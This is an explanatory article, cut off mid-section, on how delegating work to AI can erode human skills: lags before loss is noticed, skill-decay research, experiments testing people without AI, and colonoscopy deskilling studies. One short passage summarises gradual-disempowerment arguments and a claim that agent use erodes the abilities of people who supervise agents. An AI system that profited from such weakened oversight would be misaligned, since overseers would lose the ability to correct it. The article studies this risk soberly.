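# Time lags between delegating work to AI and observable loss of human capacity

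## The delays between handing over work and seeing a loss

When people let an AI system do work they used to do themselves, their own ability to do it may weaken. Whether and how much it weakens depends on the task and on how they use the system. The loss can go unnoticed for years, because a hospital department or a tax office can keep getting good results from its software after its staff have lost the skill to produce them alone. By the time anyone notices, the people who could have taught the skill may have left.

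*Delegation* means letting an AI system do a task a person would otherwise do. *Capacity* means what a person, profession, organisation or public can still do or decide without the AI. The simplest measure of a person's capacity is *unaided performance*, or how well they do the task without the AI.

### One team and four delays

Suppose twelve software engineers hand their debugging (finding and fixing faults in code) to an AI coding agent. The AI developer Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and found that 55% used its Claude models for debugging every day, more than for any other coding task. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Because they work at an AI company and have early access to its tools, their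 answers are better evidence of where other teams may be heading than of where those teams were in 2025.

The *erosion lag* is the time from the start of delegation until capacity has fallen materially. On the first day, all twelve engineers on the hypothetical team can still trace a hard fault by hand, but they then do it less often, and after a while they do it worse. The team could set a threshold for a material loss in advance, such as engineers taking 50% longer to find a standard set of planted faults without the agent. How soon they cross it depends on how fast unused skills decay, which varies a great deal between skills.

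Nobody at the company is planting faults, though. Managers see how many faults the team closes each month, and that number looks fine. Then the agent fails to fix a fault, the engineers need a week for what once took them a day, and someone writes an incident report. The *reporting lag* is the time from the fall in capacity until it appears in a record that decision-makers read. Informal complaints do not count as a record, even when they are accurate.

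The *decision lag* runs from when a record of the loss appears until someone acts on it. People may delay because one bad week can look like bad luck, and because training takes time they need to meet deadlines. The *rebuilding time* then runs from the start of corrective action until capacity is back. Corrective action might include days without the agent or having juniors sit beside seniors on hard faults.

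All of this assumes that someone can still teach. The *correction horizon* is the time from the start of delegation until rebuilding can no longer start because the teachers, authority or resources it needs are gone. For the team, it could end the day the last engineer who learned debugging by hand resigns. It could also end when the company signs contracts that it can meet only with the agent running, because no manager would then have the authority to switch the agent off.

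Something close to this sequence happened at a Finnish IT services firm, though with conventional software instead of AI. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a specialised program that handled the firm's fixed-asset accounting, which includes writing down the value of equipment, for over a decade. In 2015 management replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked the automation. The accountants had to go back to working out depreciation in spreadsheets, and found that they had lost part of their expertise. No record had shown the loss. It surfaced because management withdrew the software as part of a strategic decision, and the reporting lag would have kept growing if the software had stayed. The evidence is thin in places. The researchers conducted 18 interviews, but only three people in the first round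 mentioned the program, and only two of those worked on fixed assets. The interviews took place in 2016 and 2017, so they also cannot establish when the accountants lost the skill during the years the program was in use.

### When correction can still begin

Write E for the erosion lag, R for the reporting lag, D for the decision lag and H for the correction horizon. Correction can still begin if

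E + R + D < H.

If the inequality holds, someone acts in time, and the shortfall lasts for another B, the rebuilding time. Counted from the first material fall in capacity, it lasts R + D + B. If the inequality fails, nobody can start rebuilding, so B no longer matters.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the test. A team's capacity falls materially after two years, the fall appears in a record eighteen months later, and managers take another six months to act. They therefore act after four years. If the last capable teacher leaves after five years, they are in time. Rebuilding takes two years, so the team is back to strength after six years, having spent four years below it. If the reporting lag were three years instead of eighteen months, managers would act after five and a half years, when no one would be left to teach.

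A long erosion lag is usually less dangerous than a long reporting lag, although both add to the same side of the sum. The test can be rearranged as R + D < H − E, where the right-hand side is the window between the first material loss and the last chance to start repairing it. If debugging skill faded more slowly, E would rise, but H would tend to rise with it, because the people who could teach the skill are the same people who are losing it. The window would stay about as wide, and the team would have extra years at full strength. A longer reporting lag brings no such benefit, because capacity has already fallen and managers who do not know this keep making decisions that assume otherwise, such as hiring fewer juniors or cutting the training budget.

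An exception arises when the horizon is a fixed date, as when the teachers will all retire in the same few years whatever happens to their skill. A long erosion lag then shortens the window. In the worst case, the skill holds up well until just before the last teacher retires, and the first sign of loss appears when it is too late to repair.

### Why output stays high

The reporting lag can be long because the AI's work makes up for the lost capacity. Suppose the team used to fix 100 faults a month by hand. Three years later, the engineers and the agent together fix 150, but the engineers alone could fix only 60. The manager's chart shows a 50% gain but not the engineers' decline, because the company records only the joint result and never runs the team without the agent.

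Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that people can perform at a high level because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI". Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this. In its analysis of coding sessions with its agent Claude Code, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers, with success judged by verifiable evidence such as passing tests. The groups may well have attempted different tasks, but if accountants and engineers succeed about equally often with the agent, a high success rate is very weak evidence that someone could have done the job without it.

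A team with hidden skill loss and a team whose skills are wholly intact would produce the same chart, so high output is not evidence of either. Workers themselves may be no better able to tell. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a later journal study of an accounting firm, that workers and managers alike may not acknowledge such erosion.

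### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is an early statement of the problem, written by a psychologist about process plants and flight decks. It begins with the work left to people once designers have automated everything they can. Operators have to watch the machinery and take over when it fails, and both jobs are harder than they look.

Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire only by acting and seeing what happens, and retrieve efficiently only if they use it often. Operators take over when something has gone wrong and the situation is unusual, so they need more skill than average when they are likely to have less.

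Watching the system is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear what standard the operator should use to check them. Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can "camouflage" a machine's failure by correcting for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. The same point applies to skills. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

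Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three technology-dependent fields and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Developers and regulators commonly rely on a person to approve or stop what an agent does, and they argue that long use of such systems erodes the abilities this person needs. Their position paper reviews other people's evidence, much of it from older kinds of automation.

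*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that chooses how far to keep a worker engaged in a task that AI can mostly do. If the worker's skill is below a benchmark level, it grows when engagement is above a certain threshold and declines when engagement is below it. The threshold rises as the AI becomes more reliable, because a system that rarely fails gives the worker little practice at doing without it. To prevent the decline, the firm therefore has to keep the worker more engaged just when this seems least necessary, which reduces current output.

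People also adjust how much they delegate. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), the share of tasks handed to the AI depends on how well it performs relative to the person, while skill grows with practice and decays with disuse. A worker who delegates more loses skill, which widens the AI's relative advantage and leads to more delegation. The paper attributes the long-run risk to this feedback rather than to AI assistance itself. Such models show only what follows from their assumptions. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), for instance, proves that more AI assistance shifts the long-run distribution of skill downwards, but it assumes that assistance replaces effort one for one, which nearly guarantees the result.

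### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants monitored by former manual operators were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The former operators face *deskilling*, the loss of a skill they once had, while their successors face *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill because the machine did the work that would have taught it. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for medical trainees and add "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that is mistaken for real competence.

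Delegating work does not always cause deskilling. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite one study in which company-wide planning software caused none, and another in which workers lost knowledge of the task but made up for it with knowledge of the system, which helps only as long as the system keeps running. On never-skilling, Scientific American reports a small randomised trial in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group then averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, against 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on diagnosing errors, the skill the debugging team would need. One task and one quiz cannot establish what happens over a career.

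The two kinds of loss also run on different clocks, and the difference is easiest to see by separating a stock from a flow. The stock is the number of people who have a skill at a given time. In the case of a whole field, the *expert stock* is the number of people who can do and judge its hardest work unaided. The flows are the people who gain the skill or lose it in a given year:

stock next year = stock this year + new learners − leavers − people who have lost the skill.

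Suppose that one of the twelve engineers leaves each year and one junior reaches their standard, so the team always has twelve capable debuggers. If the agent then takes over all the easy faults on which juniors used to learn, no more juniors reach that standard. The team loses only one capable debugger a year, so it still has nine after three years and takes six years to fall to half. Never-skilling can therefore have a very long erosion lag even when juniors lose all their practice on the first day. Deskilling affects the existing engineers directly, and if all twelve get rusty together, the team can lose most of its capacity without anyone resigning.

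Counting new learners therefore reveals never-skilling earlier than counting capable people does. Hints that fewer people are learning can also appear early. One employee Anthropic interviewed in 2025 said that junior colleagues no longer came with questions as often. That is a single remark, and the juniors may have been learning well from Claude instead. A company could check by testing its junior staff without Claude.

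### Whether slow harms allow correction

A debugging team that waits too long can hire people from outside, but a profession or a public may have no one outside it to draw on. For them, the disagreement is about whether slow harms leave time to learn from mistakes.

One tradition holds that gradual change leaves time to notice and correct mistakes. Its classic source is Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). In a passage reprinted in *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front*, on the blog Acquisition Talk (2020), Lindblom advises policy-makers to expect error and proceed by small changes, since each step teaches them something about the next and so helps them avoid serious lasting mistakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes a similar approach to AI. It expects large economic and social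 effects to take decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly, and it prefers resilience to drastic intervention. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that there are many points at which to intervene between a new capability and its social impact. The rough notes published as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* conclude that people will understand a gradual risk much better once it has begun to unfold, and will respond better then than they could today, perhaps with the help of powerful AI.

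Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the opposing view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, it can weaken the means by which people keep those systems in line with their interests, such as voting and consumer choice. Losses in one domain may contribute to losses in another. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), warns of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence" over the systems on which societies depend, which could happen without a sudden takeover.

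Those who trust in trial and error expect E + R + D to stay well below H, because a slow process gives records time to accumulate and people time to react. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues also applies to H, the correction horizon, because a public would use voting and consumer choice to make repairs too. As the public loses influence, H may therefore shrink.

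## How fast unused skills fade

How soon delegating work to AI erodes human capacity depends heavily on how quickly people lose skills they stop using. Psychologists have measured this for more than a century by teaching people a skill and testing them again after days or months without practice. Because these studies didn't involve AI, the rates they found may not apply to people who delegate work to it.

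The largest collection of results is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers skills with a physical component, such as putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube. With each month of disuse, the average loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations on measures of accuracy and by 0.06 on measures of speed or of speed and accuracy combined. The *half-loss time*, the time without practice after which half the gains from training are lost, was about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for combined measures.

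### What the monthly rates mean

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. Dividing by it lets researchers pool tests that use different units, such as seconds, errors or percentages. The result is an effect size, d:

d = (average score after the break − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation.

A negative d is a loss. If everyone loses one standard deviation, a person who was average at the end of training falls to the 16th percentile of the group's scores from that time, and someone who was at the 90th percentile falls to about the 61st.

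After a year without practice, trainees would keep only about 20% of the accuracy they gained from training, based on the averages in Tatel (2023), *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the 2025 article. Training raised accuracy by an average of 1.49 standard deviations. Tatel's fitted line for the losses begins with a drop of 0.25 standard deviations and then falls by just under 0.08 a month, for a total loss of about 1.2 after a year. If trainees finished a course with an average score of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 points, they would have started at about 65 and would fall back to 68 after a year, keeping 3 of the 15 points they gained.

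The half-loss times are less reliable than the monthly rates because they compare an average gain from one set of results (560 for accuracy) with an average loss from a larger set (829). They also overstate the difference between speed and accuracy. The two monthly rates are not statistically different, and speed seems to last twice as long partly because training improved it more.

Both kinds of figure are averages of widely varying results. In Tatel's analysis, the length of the break explained only about 14% of the real differences between accuracy results and 5% of those between speed results. The rest came from the task, the training, the people and how researchers ran the test. A half-loss time of 6.5 months is therefore a reasonable starting guess for an unfamiliar skill, though it doesn't reliably predict how fast any particular skill will fade.

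### What the newer study corrected

The best-known earlier meta-analysis, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), used 189 data points from 53 articles. As Tatel reports their results, performance hardly declined within a day of training but fell by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. It declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (d = −1.15 against −0.75), and accuracy declined more than speed (−1.02 against −0.33).

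The figure for breaks of more than a year was based on only three data points, while about half of all the data points came from breaks of a week or less. Tatel's table of the 1998 results gives −1.27 for the three longest breaks, not −1.4. Arthur and colleagues sorted the breaks into bands of unequal length, and the average loss was larger at 8 to 14 days (1.52) than at 29 to 90 days (0.65). Since skills do not normally improve without practice, the bands probably contained different kinds of task.

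The newer work treats time as continuous, which allows it to estimate a monthly rate. It analyses speed and accuracy separately, because a person who slows down can make fewer errors without being any more skilled. It also leaves out tasks with no physical component, such as memorising nonsense syllables. To test how much excluding these tasks mattered, Tatel applied the 1998 method to physical skills alone, using studies published up to 1998. The loss in accuracy within a week was only 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 in the original. After more than a year, it was 2.51, based on seven data points.

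Much of the rapid early loss in the 1998 review may therefore have come from tasks like the syllable lists. The finding that cognitive skills fade more matters for AI because most of the work people delegate to it is cognitive. But memorising syllables is a poor stand-in for debugging a program or diagnosing a patient.

Long breaks are still scarce in the newer data. Of the 493 intervals in Tatel's main analysis, 44% were shorter than a week. Only 29 intervals were longer than six months, and 14 of those were longer than a year, so any claim about skills after two years without practice is mostly extrapolation.

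### Why the shape of the curve matters

A half-loss time gives only one point on the curve of skill loss, but forecasting requires the whole curve. If a skill has a half-loss time of 6.5 months and people lose the same amount every month, the share of the gain that remains after t months without practice is 1 − t/13. If they lose the same proportion of what remains each month, the share is 0.5^(t/6.5). A power curve, such as (1 + t)^−0.344, falls steeply at first and then flattens out. All three curves give 50% at 6.5 months, and Tatel's fitted line, which includes an initial drop, gives almost the same figure.

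| Months without practice | Straight line from 100% | Tatel's fitted line | Exponential curve | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 68% | 73% | 62% |
| 12 | 8% | 20% | 28% | 41% |
| 24 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 33% |

The curves all have the same half-loss time, but the share of the training gain they predict will remain after a year ranges from 8% to 41%. The choice of curve has a modest effect on the erosion lag. If a team counts the loss of a quarter of the gain as material, it reaches that point after between one and a little over three months, whichever curve is right. The choice can have a much larger effect on the correction horizon. People would lose nine-tenths of the gain, and so perhaps the ability to teach the skill, after about a year on the straight line and after more than sixty years on the power curve.

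The data on physical skills cannot settle the matter. At two years, Tatel's line implies a loss of 2.12 standard deviations, which would leave people worse than they were before they trained. (In the table, the line stops at zero.) Tatel also tried curves, which fitted the accuracy data better, but rejected them because they implied that skill rises again during part of the break.

Research on memory for facts, words and stories is larger, but its findings on the shape of the forgetting curve conflict. The theoretical paper *Retroactive interference model of forgetting* reports that most studies favour a power curve. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, compared five curves on 916 data sets and found that the power curve was the best fit least often. A logarithmic curve was the best fit most often, followed closely by a straight line and a modified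 exponential. They note that averaging people who forget at different rates can produce a power curve even when no individual follows one. An employer forecasting for a whole team would face the same effect, since the slowest forgetters keep the average higher at later times.

A close fit over a short period is also weak evidence about a long one, because two formulas that are almost indistinguishable over a month can give very different predictions for the following year. The oldest forgetting curve comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory for nonsense syllables around 1880 over intervals of up to 31 days. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, a power curve and a sum of two exponentials both account for roughly 99% of the variation in the original and repeated experiments.

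### What slows the loss

Skills seem to fade a good deal less when people practise them more at the start. *Overlearning* means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard, and a 1992 meta-analysis that Tatel cites found that it moderately improved retention (d = 0.63). *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of retention research, describes an experiment in which 80 students learned to balance on an unstable platform. Four weeks later, those who had done the most extra practice had kept more of the skill than those who had done none. In a simulated space mission, people who had trained for 60 trials lost twice as much as those who had trained for 120.

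The advantage of extra practice may not last. Gawron reports a tracking experiment in which students with eight hours of practice were no better after two years than students with one hour. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of an overlearning effect, but 87% of the studies they analysed lacked the information needed to look for one. Tatel suspects that the benefit comes from reaching the stage where a skill becomes automatic and needs little attention, which most trainees never reach.

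Occasional practice also helps. Accuracy fell by 0.06 standard deviations less per month when people had a few chances to use the skill during the break than when they had none. Sometimes the only chance was an earlier test. The differences for speed and mixed measures were not statistically significant.

Resuscitation training shows that a little practice may be enough to maintain a skill. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of paediatric resuscitation training, describes a Canadian trial with 87 healthcare providers. The group that was meant to practise at least monthly, with feedback from the equipment, improved within three months and kept the improvement at twelve. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between refreshers every three months and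 every six. However, resuscitation is a short, standard drill, so a few minutes of practice can cover most of it, but the same schedule would cover far less of what a debugger or diagnostician has to know.

How fast a skill fades also depends on the task. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell faster on laboratory tasks than on real-world tasks, and people generally retained complex skills better than simple ones. The real-world tasks were also more complex, so it is hard to say whether realism or complexity slowed the decline. Sequences of steps may be more fragile than continuous control. In a spacecraft simulation that Gawron describes, people's control of the vehicle declined only moderately during the first three months, while their performance of procedures had fallen sharply after one month. Tatel found a similar contrast between fixed-sequence and continuous tasks, but only on mixed measures.

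Medical skills fade at similarly varied rates. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months. Skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. The review also cites orthopaedic residents who had completely lost their skill at a simulated shoulder procedure after six months without using it, and anaesthetists who retained 80% of their airway skills.

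Some studies find no clear loss. Gawron reports that people who had learned to run a painting line, with 83 steps and 24 settings, showed no significant decline after 70 days. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training*, a meta-analysis of resuscitation training for children, found that pupils kept their skills for at least two to four months. Results at six to eight months were less clear, and none of the declines was statistically significant. These findings are consistent with a slow average decline, since a modest loss over ten weeks is hard to detect in a small study, but they are also a reason not to assume that every unused skill is already declining.

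### Why relearning is faster

*On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes how Ebbinghaus measured forgetting. He timed how long he took to relearn a list, rather than counting what he could still recite, and called the time he saved compared with the first learning "savings". If a list took ten minutes to learn and six to relearn, the savings were 40%. Savings shrank as the interval between learning and relearning grew, but relearning still took less time than the first learning.

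Physical skills behave similarly. In 1906 the psychologist Swift reported practising typewriting for 50 days, stopping for just over two years and then retraining for 11 days. According to Tatel's summary of this and other early self-experiments, people could not at first match their old level after a long gap, but they regained it in less time than they had originally needed to reach it. An older review that Gawron quotes found that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the original number of trials.

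Two accounts of forgetting help to explain this. In one, disuse weakens the memory of the right movements. In the other, the memory survives but later learning interferes with retrieving it. In both, a person can fail a test while retaining much of the skill. Strengthening a weakened memory takes less practice than building a new one, and a blocked memory may become accessible again after only a few attempts.

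In a microsurgery experiment, students lost some of their skill but quickly regained it. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course by having them close a slit in a silicone tube with 12 fine stitches. The median time had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes and median errors from 42 to 56, mostly because students dropped the needle or thread more often. They had kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in rated quality.

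The students then took a break of about five minutes and did the task again. Their speed returned to its end-of-course level, but their rated quality remained lower. They had warmed up before the original tests but not before the first test a year later, so part of the apparent decay may have come from the lack of a warm-up. The results could also understate the decay, because other surgical placements during the year may have kept the students in practice.

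After a short course and a year without practice, they retained well above the roughly 20% for accuracy and 52% for speed that Tatel's pooled averages would predict. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Schildt and colleagues used raw scores and medians and Tatel used standard deviations.

People who once had a skill can relearn it in much less time than their original training took, an effect called savings. People who never learned the skill don't have this advantage. Savings also help little in an emergency. A surgeon returning to work can warm up on a practice model, but someone who has to resuscitate a stranger must do it well from the first minute.

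Fast relearning also distorts the measurements. If a test has ten attempts and researchers report only the average, recovery during the later attempts hides the poor start. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) tested 150 people after a month's break on tasks that included simulated air traffic control, and found that different ways of measuring and analysing performance give biased estimates of decay. In Tatel's full data set, people did better after the break than before it in 378 of 1,352 results, 122 of them after more than a week. Tatel names relearning during the test, trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and unreported practice as likely reasons, and concludes that the true losses may be larger than the measured averages.

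### Applying the rates to people who use AI

The 2025 rates come from skills that involve movement. Tatel excluded tests that people could pass by describing a procedure or choosing the right answer, while Radvansky and colleagues excluded procedural skills and studied memory for material such as words, faces and stories. Finding a fault in a program or judging whether a contract clause is risky takes both knowledge and practised judgement, so it fits neither collection well. The 1998 results suggest that such skills might fade faster than physical ones, but the better retention of complex tasks suggests that they might fade more slowly. Neither finding is strong enough to justify raising or lowering the half-loss time.

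Another difference is that many of the studies tested people who had recently learned a skill, often in a few hours or weeks. The Australian review found that most research on health workers' skill decay concerned novices or recent graduates, and Schildt and colleagues warn that the pattern in novices may not hold for experienced practitioners. Experienced practitioners have had far more practice than any overlearning experiment provides, which probably slows their decline. Studies of pilots who have stopped flying partly test this.

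How much experience protects people also depends on whether they lose a fixed amount of skill each month or a fixed proportion. Suppose a veteran is 4 standard deviations above an untrained person and a trainee is 1.49 above. If both lose the same amount each month, following Tatel's line for accuracy, the veteran takes nearly two years to lose half of that advantage and the trainee takes 6.5 months. If both lose the same proportion, they take equally long to lose half. In either case the veteran remains better than the trainee for a long time, so a team could lose much of its capacity while its most senior members still looked impressive beside its juniors.

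Delegation also rarely stops practice completely. Even at Anthropic, most of the staff surveyed said they could fully delegate only a small part of their work. The resuscitation trials suggest that even infrequent practice can preserve a simple skill. Someone who reads and corrects an AI's work may also practice part of the skill, although checking a solution is different from producing one. But people who delegate spend the time learning new ways of working. If later learning makes older skills harder to retrieve, they could lose more than someone who took a break.

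A half-loss time of roughly 6 to 13 months is a defensible guess for a recent trainee who hands over a task completely, but it is probably too short for a veteran who still does part of the work. Because people delegate particular tasks, the average amount of practice across a whole job can hide a skill that has had none. An engineer may write code every day but not have traced a memory fault by hand for a year. To estimate how much of that skill is left, an employer would need to know when the engineer last traced one alone.

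## What happens when AI users work without it

Testing how well people work after their AI system is switched off is more direct than relying on general decay rates, because people who delegate work to AI usually still do some of it themselves. Researchers have tested people who had used AI for ten minutes, for a series of lessons and for several years. Longer use has not brought larger losses. Some of the clearest drops came after 15 minutes of use, while the longest study of doctors found no drop.

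People may score low without AI for three reasons. They may put in less effort because they have grown used to quick answers or have stopped looking as carefully. This can happen within minutes and might pass as quickly. They may never have learned the task, a problem called never-skilling that begins with the first delegated lesson. Or they may have lost the skill through disuse, which probably takes months, judging by how quickly other skills decline. People who have stopped trying need a reason to try, those who never learned need a teacher, and those who are rusty need practice.

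One test seldom separates these causes. It helps to know whether people had the skill beforehand, and how much they went on using it.

### After minutes of use

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the short experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three trials and gave a randomly chosen group a chatbot, already loaded with the solutions, for the first five to twelve problems. They then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. People could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers used skips as a measure of giving up.

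| Trial | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overstates the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants could solve three with the chatbot's answers but not without them, so the AI group kept more people who were poor at fractions. In the second trial, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone could use the chatbot. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

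The AI group's extra skipping explains at most about half of the gap in each trial, even if people would have solved every problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers. Part of the control group's lead was probably a warm-up effect, since that group had just worked through about a dozen similar problems and seen the right answer after each mistake, while the AI group had missed this practice. These adults had learned fractions years before and cannot have forgotten them in ten minutes.

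Most of the damage was among people who had asked for answers. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have cared less from the start. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but that test had only three problems, all easy.

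The participants earned a flat fee regardless of how well they answered. People whose mistakes have consequences, such as nurses and accountants, may be less likely to give up. Liu and colleagues tested everyone right after removing the chatbot, so the deficit may have lasted for days or worn off by the tenth problem.

None of the programmers in the coding trial described earlier had used the software library before, so they could not have forgotten how to use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The half who could ask a chatbot for help were not significantly faster, although all 26 of them finished, compared with 22 of the 26 who worked alone. The AI group scored lower on the quiz that followed. Shen and Tamkin attribute this, and especially the group's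 trouble with finding faults, to the fact that the control group made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

Scores varied far more within the AI group than between the two groups. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort 24 of the chatbot users into six patterns. Twelve people relied on the chatbot to write or repair their code, and they averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other twelve asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written, and they averaged about 70%, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. The four who delegated everything finished fastest, in under 20 minutes, and scored 39%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

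The trial also shows that unaided performance has become hard to measure. In two pilot studies, between 25% and 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch recruitment platforms and record participants' screens. An employer who wanted to test staff without AI would need similar precautions.

A drop in performance without AI does not necessarily mean that anyone has lost a skill. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI let consultants without technical training do data-science tasks. Without AI, the consultants could not work to the same standard, but they had not been able to before using it either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises an OECD review of generative AI, which reports that people in several studies did better work with AI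 but had no advantage once it was removed. In some cases they did worse than people who had never had AI, and only those cases suggest that using it did harm.

### After weeks or years of practice

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested high-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4. On a later exam without AI, students who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one. A version of the chatbot that acted as a guided tutor avoided most or all of that harm. Liu and colleagues describe the tutor as a partial remedy. They also cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates did worse after AI-assisted coursework, and the deficit lasted.

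The students were still learning the material, so never-skilling is the natural explanation for their lower marks. It also fits the contrast between the two chatbots, because a student who gets a hint still has to work out the answer, much like the programmers who asked for explanations and then fixed their own errors.

Teachers who see only the assisted work would have trouble spotting this. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used people's scores from a phase when AI was available to predict their later scores without it. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who had not. A teacher who ranked a class by its homework would therefore tend to overrate the students who used AI and put some students in the wrong order.

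The longest record of learners comes from Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025 and looks for a pattern in their practice records that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among people on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newer programmers who reached one of those contests, where the rules forbid AI, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better results.

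The paper's explanation is that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to supplement their practice and screen out those who use it instead of practicing. Nobody assigned the programmers to use AI, and the pattern is only an indirect sign that they did, so the study cannot establish what caused the slower growth. But if the explanation is right, an employer who tested only people who had passed a demanding exam would find little harm from AI even if many others had stopped learning.

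Questionnaires are a poor substitute for such records. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves and describes an erosion of skills. However, it asked users how confident they were of solving problems alone and did not test whether they could, and confidence can fall without any loss of skill.

### Colonoscopy in Poland, Japan and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software for colonoscopy marks suspected growths on the screen while the doctor looks. Doctors can do the examination with the software on or off, so hospitals can measure what doctors find without it.

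Three studies have examined, over months or years, how doctors who use AI in colonoscopy perform without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) compared examinations without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced the software. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre that had installed it in half of its examination rooms. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) took the software away again and measured what happened next.

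| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | No beginners | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 4,712, half without AI | 5,013 in three phases |
| Test without AI | On AI-free days in the first three months of use | In AI-free rooms over three years | After AI had gone |
| What doctors had to find | An adenoma | An adenoma | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
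| Result without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change significant |

#### Why the Polish result is in dispute

The Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The dispute is over whether other changes that winter contributed to the fall.

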